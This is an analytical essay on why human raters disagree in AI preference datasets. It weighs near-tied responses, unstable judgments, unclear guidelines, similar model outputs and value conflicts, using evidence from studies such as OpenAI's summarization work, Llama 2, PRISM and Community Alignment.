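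Ziegler and colleagues' raters often had to choose between summaries that each had some flaw, which forced them to trade one quality against another. The researchers themselves found it hard to judge such summaries consistently. A choice can therefore be difficult even when the responses differ. Developers who want to know how often raters are indifferent need to separate pairs that are alike from pairs whose strengths and weaknesses balance.

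For *Hidden Consensus*, 20 people in Malaysia judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. If forced to choose between two acceptable responses, a rater might do so almost at random, which would support the near-tie argument. But people can accept both responses and still clearly prefer one. *Hidden Consensus* interprets the result as evidence that several culturally grounded answers can be valid. It gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could refer to the independence of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. Even if a rater accepts both dates, the choice between them may matter a great deal.

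Raters' indifference between near-tied responses could therefore produce the published agreement rates, but forced choices by anonymous raters don't provide enough evidence to confirm that it does.

### Evidence that could decide

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of methods for combining preferences, reviews work by Chidambaram and colleagues on the same problem. When groups have systematically different preferences, choices between two responses can mix them up in ways that no later analysis can undo without further information. The survey therefore calls for richer feedback, such as preferences over three responses instead of two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that anonymous choices cannot reveal how much raters value a response on average. Several kinds of additional data would help to separate near-ties from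 conflict:

- A tie option or strength rating would show whether raters who split see much difference between the responses. Indifferent raters should report ties or slight preferences, while raters in conflict should report strong preferences for opposite responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that a tie option reveals how many raters have no strict preference, provided that they use it whenever this is so. Even then, a rater may answer "tie" because the responses are equally good or because they seem impossible to compare.
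- Agreement could be compared across pairs with small and large margins, as when OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of their hardest summary comparisons and 80% of their easiest. The margins should come from something other than the votes whose agreement they are meant to explain.
- Agreement after near-ties are set aside would show how much disagreement they leave unexplained. If near-ties were the whole cause, raters should agree on almost all the remaining pairs.
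- Records of who made each choice would show whether the same people keep taking the same side. Raters who prefer brevity should choose the shorter response on many pairs, whereas coin tosses on different pairs should be unrelated.
- Same-rater repeats would show whether people on opposite sides of a split stand by their choices.
- Raters' written reasons could distinguish "these are the same" from "this one is accurate, but that one is complete". Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead of comparing summaries, because two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one.

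## The view that many answers reflect unstable judgment or unclear instructions

Raters can answer without having a view, or form one on the spot that a slightly different question would have changed. They can also understand the instructions differently and so answer different questions. Raters may therefore disagree even about a pair whose responses differ a great deal. Anyone who attributes disagreement to near-ties or conflicting preferences assumes instead that each rater's answer expresses a judgment about the two responses.

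Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Position*, drawing on decades of research on surveys and decision-making. They sort raters' answers into four types:

| Type | Source of the answer | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but answers because the task requires it | Very different answers to the same item at different times |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers when the same question is worded differently |
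| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the item or misunderstands the task | Answers that make no sense, such as a high score for a broken response |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view | Similar answers over time and across wordings, in line with the rater's other attitudes |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Research on constructed preferences has found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

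An unstable answer can still be informative. A rater who would choose response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object to treating non-attitudes the same way, and to training on answers that vary with wording or the order of presentation. They also acknowledge that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they expect more problems with questions about harm, politics or emotional support.

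### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

The researchers measured inconsistency using two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, in which participants scored chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, not choices between two responses, and the PluriHarms items are users' requests.

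Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 20% of 683 pairs of items in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs.

These rates probably overstate the instability. The 56% seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, and pairing those responses would produce roughly that many. If the pool was formed this way, many of the "inconsistencies" are different scores for different responses. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a requested story was.

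A stricter test covered 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to identical responses from one model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

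The classification depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies over greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. Some of the repeats may also not show change over time, because after the first turn of a conversation PRISM displays two responses from the same model together, and for a simple greeting these can be identical.

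PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered rewordings of the same request. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the second version referred to maximizing power output, which someone unfamiliar with reactors could mistake for a legitimate engineering question. Large gaps were much rarer (5%) for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

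### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. However, their more detailed results support smaller effects.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

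The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design, so small shifts in the ratings can easily flip the majority.

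This analysis measured inconsistency differently, by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. The researchers then divided this by the variation among the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A high ratio need not mean that a rater would change their answers. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests about self-harm will have more varied scores than someone who gives them all a 95. Such distinctions could also explain part of the difference in average ratings between the two halves.

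### Unstable choices between responses

As with differences in ratings between groups, a change in one rater's scores from day to day need not change which response they prefer.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters from a graduate computer science course judge 720 response pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two people per pair. Each person rated the responses separately and, at another time, chose between them or reported no preference. The choice implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people's direct choices matched (59%).

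Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The same person picked opposite winners in the two formats 12% of the time, compared with 19% for two different people choosing directly, so unstable judgment is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

The pairs that raters strongly disagreed on also changed with the format. The overlap was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same pairs caused strong disagreement in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format. But with only two raters per pair, chance would limit the overlap even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats.

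In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty participants each judged 20 response pairs. For four of these pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

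Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. But participants may have forgotten which response they chose, since the second page did not show the two side by side, and they might have made the same choice if they had seen both again. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on raters' written reasons, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

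### Indifference, lack of a view, inattention and different criteria

An indifferent rater has compared the responses and found neither better. This is a real judgment, and it differs from three other states that can also produce disagreement:

| | If a tie option is available | If the same pair appears again | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Calls a tie | Calls a tie again | A tie option |
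| No settled judgment | May call a tie or pick either response | May answer differently | A more concrete question, or leaving the pair out |
| Inattention | May call a tie or pick either response | May answer differently, or repeat a shortcut such as picking the longer response | More time or checks on comprehension |
| A different criterion | Picks a winner | Picks the same winner | Clearer instructions |

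In a forced choice, the first three can all look like coin tosses. The fourth looks like a conflict of values.

Studies of how people read give some idea of how much inattention matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the PreferRead dataset, for which 300 people judged 1,000 response pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with three people per pair. The researchers blurred the text except near the mouse pointer so they could record what each person read. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

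Raters often decided without finishing the responses. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. But raters who disagreed had read 57% of the words and those who agreed had read 58%, which suggests that skipping was not a major cause of disagreement in this dataset.

Raters who disagreed read about 7% more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which suggests hesitation more than haste. Raters returned to a part they had already read in 54% of trials, but this was more common among those who agreed. De Langis and colleagues suggest that many raters were checking their choice before submitting it, since they most often returned to the response they went on to choose.

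Hesitation could come from a near-tie, a difficult trade-off or the lack of a settled view, and we cannot distinguish these causes from the reading data. Raters returned to a response no more often when the two responses had similar meanings, but such responses can still differ in quality. The researchers also excluded trials in which someone read less than 10% of the words, and their interface slowed people down, so raters may be more careless in ordinary work. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study that tracked eye and mouse movements, found that some people barely read the responses.

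### When the instructions leave the answer open

Suppose a user writes, "I just failed my driving test for the third time. What should I do?" Response A explains how to find out what went wrong and how to practice before the next test. Response B sympathizes, says that many good drivers needed several attempts, and suggests taking a break. The guidelines tell raters to choose the more helpful response. Nora takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses A, while Sam takes it to mean supportive and chooses B.

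Both raters see a large difference between the responses, and both would make the same choice next week. They may disagree only about the meaning of a word, even though their answers look like conflicting preferences. If asked, both would say that A gives more useful advice and that B is more comforting. A guideline to choose the more useful advice whenever a user asks what to do could end the disagreement. Sam might still think that B was better for this user, so agreement under the guideline would not prove that the two want the same thing from a chatbot.

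Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues also illustrate it with the word "helpful". Tests of consistency cannot detect it, because Nora and Sam would both pass. Interviews with raters might detect it, and so might statistical tests of whether groups respond differently to particular items.

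Cases like this support the claim that guidelines are underdetermined, meaning that two people can follow them faithfully and still choose different responses. Other explanations for disagreement support the claim less. More detailed guidelines would do little to settle a near-tie, because neither response is much better than the other. When a rater skips a paragraph that contains a serious error, the guidelines may still be clear about which response should win. Conflicts of value can persist under clear guidelines, or arise because raters are told to apply their own values, as they were in PluriHarms.

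A low agreement rate is not enough to show that guidelines are unclear. Stronger evidence would be raters explaining the same instruction differently, or agreeing more after someone clarifies it. PreferRead weakly tests the first possibility, because raters also selected a reason for each choice, such as accuracy or concision. The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

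Some researchers leave criteria open on purpose. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked for judgments of "quality" without defining it, to allow personal interpretations. Others discover only afterwards that their instructions were unclear. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), raters labeled sentences that express an evaluation, but the guidelines did not make clear whether implicit evaluations counted. The researchers could not tell what each rater had focused on, so they had trouble assessing the labels.

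*PrivacyAlign* (2026) provides indirect evidence that clarification helps. It tested AI judges on whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or omitted something important. Even careful human raters differ over which omissions matter. When the researchers showed the AI judges people's judgments on the same prompt, average kappa between the judges rose from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions and from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. Human raters given a rewritten guideline might not respond the same way as language models given examples.

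## How alike the compared responses are, and what their likeness hides

Clearer instructions would not help a rater choose between two responses that are almost the same. The near-tie argument assumes that raters often face such pairs because both responses often come from the same model or closely related models. This premise fits OpenAI's early data better than several later datasets. Even where it holds, two responses from one model can differ sharply in quality. Responses from different models can also express the same values, in which case comparing them cannot reveal whether raters disagree over those values.

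### Where the responses come from

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on 64,709 comparisons between summaries. In 26,831 of these (41.5%), both summaries came from the same version of a model. Another 28,242 (43.6%) compared a model's summary with the post author's own, and the other 9,636 (14.9%) compared summaries from two versions of OpenAI's models.

The share of same-model pairs had been 35% for the third reward model. It rose mainly because OpenAI began comparing summaries from models it had already trained on raters' choices. Two such models, each compared with itself, supplied nearly half of the 17,564 comparisons added for the final reward model. OpenAI's researchers also agreed with one another least on pairs of this kind.

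Meta saw something similar with Llama 2, a model it released in 2023. The two responses in each pair came from two variants of the model, and Meta made them more diverse by varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random the text is. Raters had to pick a winner but could mark it as only negligibly better, and they chose that option more often as the model improved. Meta explained that both responses were now good, so these pairs may have been near-ties in quality without being alike in wording.

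Several later datasets mix models more. For MultiPref, which has 10,461 response pairs, researchers paired six models in every possible combination, including each model with itself. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), they used each combination about 500 times. Six of the 21 combinations pair a model with itself, so these make up about 29% of the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia always took the two responses from different models. For the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a single model and asked it for responses that differ from one another.

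| Dataset | Source of the responses | Pairs from a single model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Versions of OpenAI's models, and the posts' authors | 41.5% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Two variants of one model | None, but all closely related |
| PRISM, first turn (2024) | 21 models | Few or none |
| PRISM, later turns (2024) | The model the participant preferred in the first turn | All |
| MultiPref (2024) | Six models in every combination | About 29% |
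| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Two of 17 models | None |
| Community Alignment (2026) | One model, asked to vary its responses | Apparently all |

Two responses from the same model are not always nearly tied. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of two clearly different summaries, apparently from one model, of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other says that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, and the second accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

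Similar wording does not guarantee a near-tie. Two answers about a medicine can match word for word except for the dose, and every rater who notices the difference should make the same choice.

### How often raters call a tie

Tie votes are more direct evidence of likeness than the origin of the responses. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *TODO* that raters called a tie in 29.4% of one published set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a much lower rate on the same website. The median tie rate among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a rate above 22.9%.

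The first calculation gives more weight to heavily used pairs of models than the second does. The website also lets visitors answer that both responses are bad, and the two analyses may have treated that answer differently.

MultiPref's raters could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diverging Preferences*). In a version of the data filtered by length, raters called a tie in 26.3% of judgments (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). This is close to the share of same-model pairs, but the tied pairs need not be the same-model pairs, because raters can prefer one of two responses from the same model and call a tie between responses from different models.

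These rates are too low for the strongest version of the near-tie argument, in which almost half of all pairs would have to be ties to explain OpenAI's 73% agreement rate. If raters also disagreed fairly often on clear pairs, a quarter would be enough, and the rates for MultiPref and the Chatbot Arena conversations are closer to that. The comparison is rough because the projects used different raters. Raters may also pick a winner when they see only a tiny difference, which would hide some near-ties.

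Ties in AI-scored data can occur without any judgment that two responses are equally good. For UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, GPT-4 scored responses on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Guo and colleagues found that the two overall scores were identical in 17.0% of about 383,000 pairs. Rounding or a coarse scale can produce identical scores, and two responses with different strengths can reach the same total.

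Some of these ties are recorded as preferences before training. A widely used version of UltraFeedback lists a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt, even though 12.1% of the pairs have identical scores. Guo and colleagues give the example of two answers about Ninette de Valois, who founded the Royal Ballet. Both say she was a dancer and choreographer, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred. A model trained on it therefore learns a preference that the scores do not support.

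### A survey with responses that differ in values

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether ordinary sampling gives people a real choice between values. They used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help talking to a parent. For each prompt, a Llama model wrote short responses reflecting different perspectives. The researchers then selected three, labeling two as opposite ends of a scale of values and the third as balanced between them.

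Most of these sets varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first contrasts traditional and religious values with secular-rational ones, which emphasize reason and social change. The second contrasts survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, with self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three labeled responses and the model's default. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each scale. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations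 of values.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in their own words, and an AI judge placed their responses on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The study reports that they match only 41% of human preference scores.

The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on each of the two scales as the model with the lowest average on that scale. It doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' responses, because it includes people more secular than any of the models and leaves out people only slightly more traditional than the least secular model.

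The spread of people's scores also doesn't prove that they have stable, different values. Each person saw about seven prompts per scale, if the prompts were evenly divided. People choosing at random among the three labeled responses would average 0.5 in the long run, but over seven prompts about a quarter of them would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. It would be better evidence if people who chose traditional responses to some prompts also chose them for others. A smaller preliminary study offers some support. About 1,000 people wrote their preferred responses to four prompts, and the researchers found that these two scales stood out in those responses.

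### Why ordinary sampling leaves some values out

Developers usually sample the responses in existing datasets independently, so a secular first response does not make a secular second one less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses this way and found that, averaged over models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase the variety of values, since more random wording can still express the same values.

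The researchers' alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes each kind of response less likely once the set contains one like it. They asked one model to write all four responses together, so it could take its earlier responses into account when writing the later ones. The instruction was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Although it named neither value, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%.

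To see how this affects training, the researchers replaced human raters with an AI judge that always chose the response closer to a given value. They fine-tuned two Llama models on its choices, using prompts from PRISM and three sets of responses. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed that value little more often than the original models, even with PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models. With the deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons with the originals.

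On 120 comparisons that people had labeled, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional-secular scale and 78% on the survival-expression scale. But the same judge labeled all three datasets, so its errors are unlikely to explain why only one of them worked. The judge's goal stayed the same throughout, but its labels had almost no effect on the trained models when the paired responses differed little. Labels from human raters with firm values could also have little effect when the responses are that similar.

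The Community Alignment dataset could show how much people disagree when responses do differ in values. It contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, but the main text of the paper gives no agreement rate for these prompts. Such a rate could not be compared directly with the 73% from OpenAI's projects, because Community Alignment's raters chose among four responses instead of two.

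### How much value conflict an agreement rate can reveal

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss, and contrast a response that appeals to the user's faith with a secular one. If both responses are secular, a religious rater and a nonreligious rater may both choose the warmer one, and their agreement hides a real difference between them. They may also disagree for a reason unrelated to religion, such as one of them liking shorter answers.

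The survey's figures make it possible to estimate how rarely an ordinary pair would bring out such a difference. Let q be the chance that a sampled response expresses traditional values. If 15% of independently sampled sets of four contain at least one such response, then

1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15

q ≈ 0.04

The chance that a pair contains exactly one traditional response is

2 × q × (1 − q) ≈ 0.08

About 8% of pairs would therefore offer a choice between a traditional response and another kind. The same calculation gives about 16% for survival values.

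Suppose there are two populations of raters. In the first, everyone has the same values. In the second, half of the raters always choose the traditional response when only one of the two is traditional, and the other half always reject it. On these pairs, two raters from the first population always agree, while two from the second agree half the time. On all other pairs, two raters from the same population agree 73% of the time, whichever population it is.

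| Share of pairs that differ in values | Agreement if everyone has the same values | Agreement if raters are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 8% | 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 87% | 62% |

With 8% of pairs differing in values, a population evenly split over tradition has an agreement rate only four percentage points below that of a population that fully agrees about it. Published agreement rates vary by more than that for other reasons, such as how carefully a project trains its raters. If half the pairs differed in values, the gap would be 25 points.

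If raters often disagree about responses that express the same values, something else must cause most of that disagreement, such as near-ties, differences in taste or careless reading. Agreement rates, whether low or high, are then weaker evidence of whether raters share values. For example, raters may all sincerely call two secular responses to a grieving user a tie, even if some of them would have strongly preferred a religious response. A developer that samples responses independently narrows the range of values in the responses before any rater chooses. The near-tie argument can therefore be right about the pairs that raters saw without showing that raters want the same thing from a chatbot.

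The 8% estimate covers only everyday prompts in English and one scale of values. Prompts about politics or dangerous requests may produce sharper differences. The models leaned less strongly towards secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values.

### Alike in meaning, different in form

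Researchers also dispute how alike different models' responses are in general. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models had become an "Artificial Hivemind", with each model repeating itself and different models producing similar responses. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

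In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 other models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The responses did not form two groups, but they were still highly concentrated. Two responses drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time, even though they would usually come from different models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, so other prompts should produce more variety.

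Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity between lists on a scale where 1 means identical. They compared the scores for responses to the same prompt with the scores for responses to different prompts, which were typically about 0.11. But any two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence.

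The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the stricter baseline does not remove the effect entirely. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts, which would show whether this much similarity is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they do not rule one out.

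Embedding similarity is a poor guide to what a rater notices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar 90 response pairs were in meaning and in form, with three people rating each pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, but its correlation with the ratings of form was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The raters did not judge which response was better, so a pair they considered similar was not necessarily a near-tie.

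Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated how far apart two responses were when they came from the same model (D_intra), from different models (D_inter), or from randomly chosen models and prompts (D_random), and combined these distances into a score:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

A score of 1 means that different models' responses to a prompt are as close as two responses from one model, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random responses. The score was 0.91 for embedding similarity but 0.43 for length, 0.24 for the use of headers and about 0.1 for how responses open and close. Two responses from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, compared with 1,511 for responses from different models.

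A pair from two different models may therefore express much the same content in very different ways. *Diverging Preferences* gives an example where raters disagreed over two responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters can have firm and opposite views about such a pair even if they share all their values, so similar content doesn't make it likely that a split vote came from indifference.

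Whether both responses come from the same model may matter more now than it did a few years ago. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models released between 2024 and 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. A developer that draws both responses from one recent model should therefore expect more near-ties than in 2024, and one that pairs different models should expect more choices between styles. Two projects that pair responses in these different ways could report different agreement rates even if the same people judged the same prompts.

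## Whether raters agree more when one response is clearly better

If near-ties cause most disagreement, raters should split on closely matched responses and nearly always agree when one response is clearly better. Several projects have relevant data, and in most of them agreement rises with the margin between the responses. However, they measured the margin differently, some by how strongly a rater preferred one response and others by which models wrote the responses. They also measured different kinds of agreement, some between two people and others between a person and a model.

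Agreement can also rise for purely arithmetic reasons. If 90% of raters prefer response A, two randomly chosen raters will agree 82% of the time, and if 60% prefer it, they will agree 52% of the time. These figures are the same whether the minority wavered or firmly preferred B. Similarly, an evenly divided population has an average margin of zero even if nobody is indifferent, so a margin calculated from the votes can't explain why the votes differ.

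### Meta's accuracy figures

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, wrote that Meta's raters agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones, but gave no numbers. The table that people often cite for this claim shows the accuracy of Meta's reward models instead.

Each rater wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch and counted how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response that the rater had chosen:

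| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model on safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Safety model on helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of agreement because it also depends on which model makes the predictions. The first and third rows cover the same human choices, but accuracy in the "significantly better" column is 16 points lower in the third row because a different model made the predictions.

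Accuracy sets a lower limit on agreement. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't match raters more often than someone who always picked the majority's choice. If it matches 80.7% of choices, the majority's favorite must receive at least that share, and two raters must agree at least 0.807² + 0.193² = 69% of the time. They could agree 100% of the time if every mismatch is the model's error. For "negligibly better", the possible range is 50% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from accuracy alone that agreement rises with the margin. The calculation also assumes that a second rater would have marked the preference as equally strong.

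Raters still probably agree more when one response is clearly better, because the reward models' accuracy fell steadily as preferences weakened. On the weakest preferences, the models did little better than chance, as they would if raters had chosen almost at random. But the models may also have missed subtle differences that people can see. Meta trained its reward models to separate the scores more widely for stronger preferences, but this did not create the pattern. Without that adjustment, accuracy on the helpfulness data still fell from 79.1% for the strongest preferences to 54.5% for the weakest.

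Near-ties can't account for the errors in the first column, which covers pairs where a rater found one response significantly better. The helpfulness model scored the other response higher 19% of the time. Either the model was wrong or the rater had an unusual preference. The safety model did so only 6% of the time, but Meta had left out every comparison in which a rater chose an unsafe response over a safe one, which removed some of the disagreement before the test.

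Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between people in a separate evaluation, where three raters compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. They used Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for similar ratings. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which chatbots the raters were comparing. It was near the low end when the chatbots were evenly matched, such as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the high end when one chatbot usually won, such as when a smaller Llama 2 model beat the Falcon chatbot more than 75% of the time.

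This is direct evidence that people agree more when the chatbots differ more in quality, although the statistic may exaggerate the effect. Gwet's method attributes little agreement to chance when one answer dominates. In its simplest form, with two possible answers, raters who chose at random but each had a 75% chance of picking chatbot A would score 0.40, compared with 0 on Cohen's kappa.

As Meta's chatbot improved, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Better responses may not be the only reason, because over 14 weeks the weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as new raters joined, and Meta asked raters to write progressively harder prompts. But if the responses did become more evenly matched, agreement could have fallen during the project without any change in what raters wanted.

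### Easy and hard pairs of summaries

OpenAI's summarization project compared agreement between people across different kinds of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues reported how often two researchers chose the same summary. If both researchers were equally likely to choose the better summary, the formula from the near-tie argument gives that probability:

| Summaries in the pair | Researchers agreed | Implied chance of choosing the better one |
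|---|---|---|
| Two high-temperature samples from one model trained on raters' choices | About 65% | 77% |
| Two from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written summaries | 73% | 84% |
| A high-temperature sample from a model of the second kind, and the post author's summary | About 80% | 89% |

The 73% in the middle row and the project's 77% agreement between researchers and raters both come from pairs written by that one model, not from the whole dataset. The project used these pairs because the researchers had judged more of them than of any other kind.

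These rates exclude declared indifference, so the 35% disagreement in the first row is between people who each said they preferred one summary. Many may have had only a slight preference, so excluding declared ties does not remove every near-tie.

Sorting pairs by kind doesn't depend on the votes, but it is only a rough guide to the margin between the two responses. When OpenAI's raters compared authors' summaries with those of a larger model trained only on human-written summaries, they chose the model's 43% of the time, so neither source was better by a wide margin on most posts. The model produced its most likely text in that test, which was usually better than a high-temperature sample. Even so, researchers could agree 80% of the time on such pairs only if many of them had a clear winner, sometimes the author's summary and sometimes the model's.

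The least skilled hired raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and the most skilled agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs. This difference combines the effects of rater skill and pair difficulty.

Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparison with each other. That would be unlikely if their disagreements came from firm conflicting preferences, since discussion would not remove a difference between one researcher who valued brevity and another who valued detail. Missed details and unclear criteria better explain the disagreements. One researcher might point out that a summary contains an invented fact, or the two might decide that accuracy matters more than coverage. OpenAI's instructions left such decisions open, because they listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the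 post to matching its style, but gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another.

Near-ties are also compatible with the 95% agreement after discussion, because someone who barely prefers a summary has little reason to insist on that choice. But people who have just discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently, and one may defer to another. Having the researchers judge new pairs separately after the discussion would be more informative. They should agree more often on those pairs if they had settled on a criterion, but not if they had only compromised on near-ties.

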